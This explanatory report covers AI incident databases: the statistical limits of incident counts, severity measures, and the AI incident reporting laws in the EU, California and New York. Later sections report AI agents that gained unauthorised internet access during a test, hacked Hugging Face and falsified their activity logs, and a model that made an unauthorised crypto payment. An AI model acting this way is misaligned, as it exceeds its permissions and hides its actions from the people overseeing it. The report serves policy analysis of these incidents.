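*recorded incidents = exposure × rate of harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm enters the record*

Paligo's percentages imply about 689 software incidents and 212 vehicle incidents, or 3.25 times as many software incidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that people spend 100 times as many hours with AI software as with AI-equipped vehicles, and that both kinds of harm are equally likely to enter the database. If software and vehicles caused harm at the same rate per hour, there would be 100 times as many software incidents. Since there are only 3.25 times as many, vehicles would be causing harm about 31 times as often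 per hour (100 ÷ 3.25).

The table keeps the same hypothetical exposure and changes only the chance of recording.

| Which harm is more likely to enter the database? | Vehicles' rate of harm per hour, compared with software's |
|---|---|
| Software harm, 5 times as likely | 154 times as high |
| Both equally likely | 31 times as high |
| Vehicle harm, 10 times as likely | 3 times as high |
| Vehicle harm, 31 times as likely | About the same |
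| Vehicle harm, 100 times as likely | About a third as high |

Rough figures suggest that vehicle harms are more likely to enter the database. Paligo's 212 vehicle incidents equal about 3% of the crashes that companies have reported to the US road-safety regulator. The nearest equivalent for software is online crime. Cybernews found 132 fraud entries for 2025, equal to about 0.6% of the 22,364 complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received that year. On these figures, a vehicle crash is about five times as likely to be in the database as an AI-related crime, and adjusting for this would reduce the 31 to about six. Both percentages are crude, because the vehicle was not at fault in many of the crashes, one database entry can cover thousands of fraud victims, and many victims never contact the FBI.

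Better statistics can't fully make up for missing reports. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes how to calculate the range of true harm rates consistent with a set of reported incidents. The range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

It is also hard to choose a unit of exposure. The hypothetical uses hours because there is no obvious way to compare a mile with a conversation, but hours are a poor measure for fraud, since the victim of a deepfake scam never uses the software that made the video. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm for deepfake scams and cyberattacks, but could not establish a trend for either. Attackers do not disclose how many people they target, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. Scams are the largest of the database editors' groups, so the rate of harm is unknown for a large part of the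 software total.

Exposure, meaning how much a system is used, matters only for claims about how dangerous the system is to use. PPC Land's headline, that most AI harm comes from software, is about total harm. Estimating total harm from database entries requires knowing how likely each kind of harm is to be recorded and how severe it is. If a software harm were more than 3.25 times as likely to enter the database as a vehicle harm, vehicles would cause more harms than software despite having fewer entries.

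### When incidents rise and the risk per use falls

Mengesha and colleagues analyzed a case where the count is misleading. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users raised the subject. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which looks like a sixfold increase in danger.

To estimate what had actually happened, the 2026 analysis started with ChatGPT's published user numbers and scaled them up to cover other chatbots. It then applied OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, and the company's test results for how often its models responded badly. The analysis put the rate of bad responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

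| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

A user who raised the subject in 2025 was therefore less likely to get a bad response than a user who raised it in 2024, but more people got bad responses because use had tripled. A regulator estimating how many people need help should look at the total, but the rate is the better measure of whether the product has improved.

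The estimate relies on strong assumptions. It treats other chatbots as if they behaved like ChatGPT, although the companion chatbots that teenagers use are often designed to be more agreeable. OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true rates were probably lower in both years. A bad response also does not necessarily cause an injury. After allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% chance that exposure rose while the risk per conversation fell, a 10% chance that the risk per conversation rose, and a 32% chance that the data cannot show which happened.

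### What gets into the record

Before a harm appears in a database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six steps as a funnel, in which the losses compound. If 80% of harms of one kind get through each step, 26% reach the database. If 50% of another kind get through each step, fewer than 2% do, so a moderate difference at each step becomes a 17-fold difference overall.

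News value affects which incidents are recorded. The 962 incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* had between one and 58 reports each, and the database's editors can easily miss an event that only one outlet covered. Atherton told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

Slow harms are as hard to record with chatbots as with social media feeds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence and subtle persuasion as examples. It also notes that all its incidents come from third parties, such as journalists or litigants, rather than from children's own accounts.

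News interest can also fade as a technology becomes familiar, and fatal crashes that once made national news may now get only a paragraph in a local paper. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database that listed Tesla as the deployer, more than for any other company. Paligo's figure of 3.1%, from at least a year later, implies about 44. Tesla has reported an average of about 60 driver-assistance crashes a month to the US regulator since 2021, so an increase of about five entries cannot reflect the number of crashes.

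Incident counts also depend on language and country. The same paper found that the United States accounted for 46.9% of incidents in the AIAAIC archive, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. China has about four times as many people as the United States and uses AI heavily, so it is unlikely to have only an eighth as many incidents. The gap more likely reflects the archive's use of English-language sources.

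Lawsuits can add some incidents to the record and keep others out. A legal complaint describes a private injury in a public document that journalists can report and editors can cite, which is how many chatbot cases became known. But opponents in court may also obtain a company's internal records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that this risk discourages the companies that best understand their systems' failures from documenting them as harms. Many collect bug reports and user complaints instead. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found few cases involving the internal processes of companies and governments, because these organisations rarely disclose them.

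Incident databases record some harms more than once. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a death, a lawsuit months later and a subsequent court hearing may become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for their study of self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combines several sources into 1,901 incidents, instructs a language model to keep two records separate when it cannot determine whether they describe the same event. The stated reason is that a mistaken merger erases an incident, which does more damage than a duplicate. This is sensible for an archive, but it inflates the count of heavily reported events.

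### What the editors choose to research

In August 2026, the AI Incident Database's editor, Atherton, warned against reading its totals as frequencies. In the roundup of the 148 entries added between May and July, Atherton wrote that some clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors had researched in that period. These clusters do not measure how often harm occurred in a country or involved a particular company.

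Kosovo is the clearest example. Reports of AI-generated videos around its election led Atherton to search the local news, working backwards through older coverage. The search produced 15 entries, or 10% of the total, from a country of fewer than two million people. Fourteen of them are in the political influence group, which ranks second with 25 entries. Without Kosovo, the group would have 11 entries and share sixth place with chatbots and AI agents, so one editor's decision to investigate one country changed how important this kind of harm appears.

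Counting incidents by the date they were added can also distort their timing. Eleven of the 148 entries concern robotaxis, but eight of those events took place before May 2026, the earliest in February 2025. A chart based on when entries were added would show a surge of robotaxi incidents in the summer of 2026, even though most of them happened over the previous 15 months.

These searches make the archive a worse statistical sample but a better record. Few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have learned of the videos. The AI Incident Database (2026) also points out that scams often exploit trusted local figures, so an archive limited to English-language news would miss how scammers adapt the same scam to each country.

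### How severe are the incidents?

Even a complete count would not measure total harm, because incidents vary widely in severity. In Paligo's data, vehicles would account for more harm than software if the average vehicle incident were more than 3.25 times as severe as the average software incident. That is quite possible, since Paligo describes vehicles as the category most associated with injury and death, but it did not publish severity figures.

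The early CSETv0 sample does have severity ratings. According to the AI Incident Database, annotators rated the incidents as follows:

| Severity | Incidents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 46 | Minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to put right |
| Minor | 19 | Limited damage to property, politics, society or civil liberties |
| Moderate | 12 | Injuries without deaths, or material damage to finances or rights |
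| Severe | 6 | A few people killed or gravely injured, or major disruption to a region or country |
| Unclear | 16 | |

Nearly half of the incidents were negligible, while eight of about 100 involved deaths. A few cases could account for most of the harm in the sample. The ratings also include near misses, so an event that almost killed someone can be rated "severe" even if nobody was hurt.

The severity ratings are not entirely consistent. All eight fatal incidents should be rated severe or critical (the highest level, for events that kill many people), but the published numbers allow at most seven incidents at those two levels. Annotators must therefore have given at least one fatal incident a lower or unclear rating. The published summary does not break down severity by system type, so it does not show how many of the deaths involved vehicles.

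MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the more detailed scale that MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses to rate each incident from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and damage to civil rights. Ten come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. Readers can filter the MIT AI Risk Repository's interactive charts by severity and by the system's purpose, but its written findings do not compare the severity of software and vehicle incidents. Such a comparison would also need caution, since MIT's two expert reviewers often disagreed about severity.

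*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analysed an earlier version of these ratings, with ten categories and 1,498 incidents. It found that direct financial harm had the lowest positive rating in 1,166 incidents and the highest in ten. The lowest rating includes incidents with no financial harm, so not all of the 1,166 incidents caused a small loss.

The same paper also shows that a severity ranking can mislead. On a measure of how far ratings lean towards the severe end, malicious content ranked first among direct harms and environmental harm last. A second measure, which rises when incidents bunch together at any one level of severity, reversed those positions. It would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and environmental harm scored 0.461 because nearly all the incidents did little or no environmental damage. The paper suggests that the top categories may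 deserve closer attention, though it also warns that a high score does not mean greater severity.

### Deaths, money or people affected

Any ranking by severity also depends on which kind of harm one measures. Three entries from Atherton's August roundup illustrate this.

| Incident | Deaths | Money lost | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1552: fatal crash at a Texas home, reportedly with Tesla's driver assistance on | At least one | Not stated | Those in or near the crash |
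| 1596: fraudulent transfers after a purported deepfake of a company director | None reported | About $1.11 million | One company |
| 1585: mistaken bans by Discord's automated moderation | None reported | Not stated | More than 8,000 |

The crash comes first by deaths, the deepfake fraud by money and the Discord bans by people affected.

Combining the three measures requires judging how much each harm matters. US transport officials, for example, value preventing one death at more than $13 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, the crash outweighs the fraud by more than ten to one. It also outweighs the Discord bans unless each ban counts as a loss of more than about $1,600. That seems far too high for a few days without a chat account, but perhaps not for the loss of a business or years of messages. People who value these harms differently can reasonably rank the incidents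 differently using the same data.

### What incident records are good for

The best reason to collect incidents is that a single well-documented case proves that a harm can happen and often shows how. In June 2026 a Zoox robotaxi reportedly drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, which prompted a recall over how the company's vehicles detect heavy smoke. People could see that the problem was worth fixing without knowing how often robotaxis encounter smoke.

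Incidents also reveal failures that nobody thought to predict. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* compared its 202 cases with earlier lists of AI risks and found kinds of incident that the lists had missed. In April 2026, a purportedly AI-generated image reportedly misled authorities in Daejeon, South Korea, who were searching for an escaped wolf. A risk assessment for an image generator would probably not have included that.

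McGregor argues that without a shared record of failures, every product team starts with no knowledge of earlier ones. The number of recorded cases is also a minimum for how many times a harm has occurred, provided the reports are true and none are duplicates. Many entries in the AI Incident Database are allegations, so this minimum is uncertain.

The AI Incident Database is modelled on incident reporting in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a system that NASA runs. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, considers these voluntary reports very effective for identifying hazards, but advises against using them to work out distributions or trends, because many events go unreported and most reported events are not investigated. Paligo's percentages are the kind of distribution that the FAA warns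 against drawing from such reports.

Counts still have some value. Ten similar cases from unconnected sources are better evidence of a recurring fault than one case, and can help investigators decide where to look first. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods. The Kosovo and Tesla figures show that the biases in the AI Incident Database are not constant, so a trend is convincing only if the editors searched the same way throughout.

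### Why a count cannot predict rare catastrophes

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent record on personal injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2012). On the day of the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, BP and Transocean officials were praising the rig's workers for their low injury rate.

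The injury figures may have been accurate, but they didn't measure the risk of an explosion. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, from the US Chemical Safety Board, explains that companies typically tracked injuries from slips, trips and falls. The explosion happened because a tower overfilled with flammable liquid, which is unrelated to how often workers trip. The unit also had a long history of leaks and fires, and counting those would have given a better warning. The industry later adopted such indicators, and BP began to track gas releases and overdue inspections.

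The AI Incident Database is poorly suited to predicting a coming disaster because it normally leaves out events in which a system's own safeguards prevented the harm. A rise in dangerous actions that safeguards only just stopped might be the most useful sign of one, but most of that information stays inside companies.

If none of Paligo's 1,406 incidents was a catastrophe, the true share of catastrophes could still be as high as 3 in 1,406, or about 0.2%, by a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. The editors added 257 entries in six months of 2026, and 0.2% of a year's entries at that pace is about one. A record with no catastrophes would therefore be compatible with roughly one a year, even if the entries were a random sample and the technology did not change.

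AI is changing too quickly for past incidents to be a good guide to future danger. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. They argue that insurers' usual models, which rely on past losses, will therefore always lag behind the risk. They also point out that more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so a single defect could cause thousands of losses at once. An archive of mostly separate events gives little indication of how large the combined loss could be.

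Trout and colleagues recommend modelling specific disaster scenarios, such as the failure of a major model provider, and testing systems before they cause losses. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and would benefit if insurers took this advice. But insurers need a method like this for disasters that have not happened yet, because they have no past claims to count.

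## Which AI incidents must companies report?

Companies must report only a few kinds of AI incident to a regulator. As of December 2026, the AI-specific reporting duties in force in the EU and California cover serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU's wider rule for high-risk systems is on hold, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older rules cover some machines. For example, an order requires carmakers to report crashes to NHTSA. Most other harm, including ordinary chatbot errors and harmful recommendations, becomes known only through journalists, researchers or lawsuits.

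### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring, credit and policing | A death, other serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | No duty to publish |
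| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in force) | Developers of the most powerful models | Similar serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
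| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| California's SB 243 (first reports due July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | No single event; a yearly count of referrals to crisis services | Yearly | The state publishes the data |

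Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reporting only for high-risk systems. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so Article 73 has little practical effect until then.

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also monitor the news,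 research papers and incident databases for cases involving their models, so an entry in the AI Incident Database could lead to an official report.

A single death can be a serious incident under the AI Act even if the AI contributed only indirectly, so a suicide after long conversations with a powerful chatbot could qualify. But the developer would first have to learn of the death and accept that its model probably played a part. OpenAI denies that its model played a part in the death of Adam Raine.

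California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need almost four months for that. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

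1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
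3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide would probably not fit any of these descriptions. The third, loss of control, is the closest, but the law does not define the term, and a chatbot that gives a user a dangerous answer has not obviously escaped anyone's control.

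An earlier draft of SB 53 covered more incidents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that lawmakers narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases in which someone suffers physical harm. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

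In California, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which may pass the reports to other parts of government. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office is required to review only the companies' reports. Its first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may contain very little, because so few companies are covered and the threshold for reporting is so high.

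New York's final law largely adopts California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. That period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened registration for large developers in November, and its attorney general has created an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

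The public will not be able to request these reports either, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would inform more officials but not the public.

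California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. As enacted in 2025, it also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports won't show how often the safeguard failed or how many users came to harm. The operator of a chatbot that missed every warning sign would report zero referrals. New York has required similar safeguards since November 2025 but doesn't require incident reports.

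### Two cases that the rules miss

None of these rules cover online shops' recommendation systems. Hoffmann describes an audit of Amazon in which search results for popular vaccine-related terms ranked products containing misinformation above accurate ones. Users who had interacted with such products were then more likely to see misinformation on their homepages.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to a shop's ranking system that isn't a frontier model, and the EU does not class product recommendations as high-risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems every year and publish a report, but it does not require a notice each time a system promotes something harmful. The bias became public because researchers looked for it, and Air Canada's chatbot error became public because a customer took the airline to a tribunal.

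The other case involved OpenAI, a frontier AI company. In the summer of 2026, its agents gained unauthorised internet access during an internal cybersecurity test, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and falsified parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said SB 53 was not intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

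Three of the four categories are easy to rule out, since there is no sign that the breach injured anyone or caused damage on the scale of $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out because it requires no injury, and falsified logs can hide an agent's actions from the people monitoring it. The law's text excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, although Mission Local describes the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test was about cybersecurity, so the exclusion may not apply. Officials could still have decided that the falsified logs did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

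OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The breach fell below the reporting threshold in California, OpenAI's home state. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have revealed weak safeguards before the test. Nobody can know whether the audits would have prevented the breach.

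### What companies disclose without a duty

OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. The researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. A company can set such conditions when it volunteers for an investigation, but a regulator with legal powers could demand more.

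OpenAI also set up a public page for incidents in which its models acted without authorisation. By mid-October 2026, the page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet during testing on 26 June, which OpenAI did not discover until September.

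That delay shows that a short reporting deadline achieves little if a company does not keep good logs and check them. California's 15 days run from discovery, so even if the payment had been reportable, the deadline would not have started running until September. New York's 72 hours would not have helped either, unless OpenAI had learned enough earlier to suspect an incident. When a company reports nothing, it is also hard for outsiders to tell whether it had anything to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

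Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also inform investors of a cybersecurity incident, on a public form called the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The form has no equivalent item for AI incidents. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding one, along with a permanent section on AI risks in annual reports.

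Unlike reports to California, these filings would be public. But a test designed for investors would miss many serious harms. For example, if a company with $100 billion in annual revenue lost a $10 million lawsuit over a user's death, the payment would be 0.01% of its revenue and might not be material unless the case threatened its reputation or exposed it to many similar claims. Strauss and colleagues also want to reverse 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting, since a new item on the form would not apply to them.

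### Where should oversight aim?

Researchers disagree about whether reporting rules should focus on the most capable models. Hoffmann argues they should not, because the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many recorded incidents involve systems that do a single job, such as Starbucks' scheduling software, which gave workers unpredictable shifts and incomes. Errors, malfunctions or bias contributed to 89 incidents in a random sample of 200. In another 48, too little was known about the system to tell whether someone had built it to cause harm or misused an ordinary one.

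Those 48 cases are a good argument for mandatory reports, which could identify the system involved. The evidence on capability is weaker because Hoffmann relies on examples and does not measure how capable each system was or how much people used it. The examples show that simple systems can do serious harm, but they do not rule out that more capable models are more dangerous. They also come from past events, while SB 53 mainly addresses disasters that have not yet happened.

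CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* outlines a possible wider system. Companies and others responsible for an AI system would have to report certain incidents in any sector to an independent body, such as a government agency or professional association.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the spread of AI agents. It argues that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to an agent's risk, and that rules should account for the agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where people deploy it. For example, researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

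The developer of a model that anyone can download often cannot see what happens after it is downloaded. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents. They also point out that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

GovAI focuses on frontier developers and wants regulators to learn more from each incident. Its brief recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, fix the failures and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

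California may widen its incident reporting rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for wider reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations do not yet change companies' duties.

The proposals differ most clearly in which additional cases companies would have to report. The table shows how they would apply to the two cases above and to a hypothetical one in which an agent built on a small downloadable model deletes a customer's files.

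| Case | SB 53 now | GovAI's proposal | Matias and Zhang's proposal | CSET's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No report, according to state officials | Report and probably an independent investigation | Report | Report |
| Small agent deletes a customer's files | No report | Probably no report | Probably a report | Report if the damage is serious enough |
| Amazon's vaccine rankings | No report | No report | Unclear | Report only if the rules cover gradual harm |

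SB 53 does not require a report on the Hugging Face breach because the harm was too small or of the wrong kind. It does not require one on Amazon's rankings because it does not cover the system. Lowering the threshold for harm would fix the first problem, and covering more systems would fix the second. The two changes are mostly compatible in principle, so a legislature could make both.

They compete more in practice, because a regulator has limited staff. Suppose a broad scheme brings in 50,000 reports a year and each takes 15 minutes to read and sort. That adds up to 12,500 hours of work, or about seven full-time employees. If a thorough investigation occupies three people for three months, those seven employees could instead complete about nine investigations a year. A small new office might have to choose between the two, though a well-funded agency could do both.

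The two approaches also need different rules on secrecy. GovAI proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Companies might be less candid if every report appeared under their names, but the public cannot compare companies whose reports stay secret. In American aviation, NASA keeps the reports it collects confidential, while the NTSB publishes the findings of its investigations.

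Broad reporting would produce many short records in a common format. Regulators could use them to see which products hurt people most often, in which sectors and how badly, but would learn little about why a particular model failed. Investigations of frontier systems would produce a few detailed accounts, based on internal logs, of how a failure happened and which safeguards did not work. These could help prevent similar failures, but regulators would learn almost nothing from a dozen of them about how common each kind of harm is.

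The broad records would be more useful for comparing chatbots fairly with robots or self-driving cars, but only if the rules set the same threshold for harm for every kind of system and made companies report how much people use each one. None of the rules in force in December 2026 requires companies to report use.
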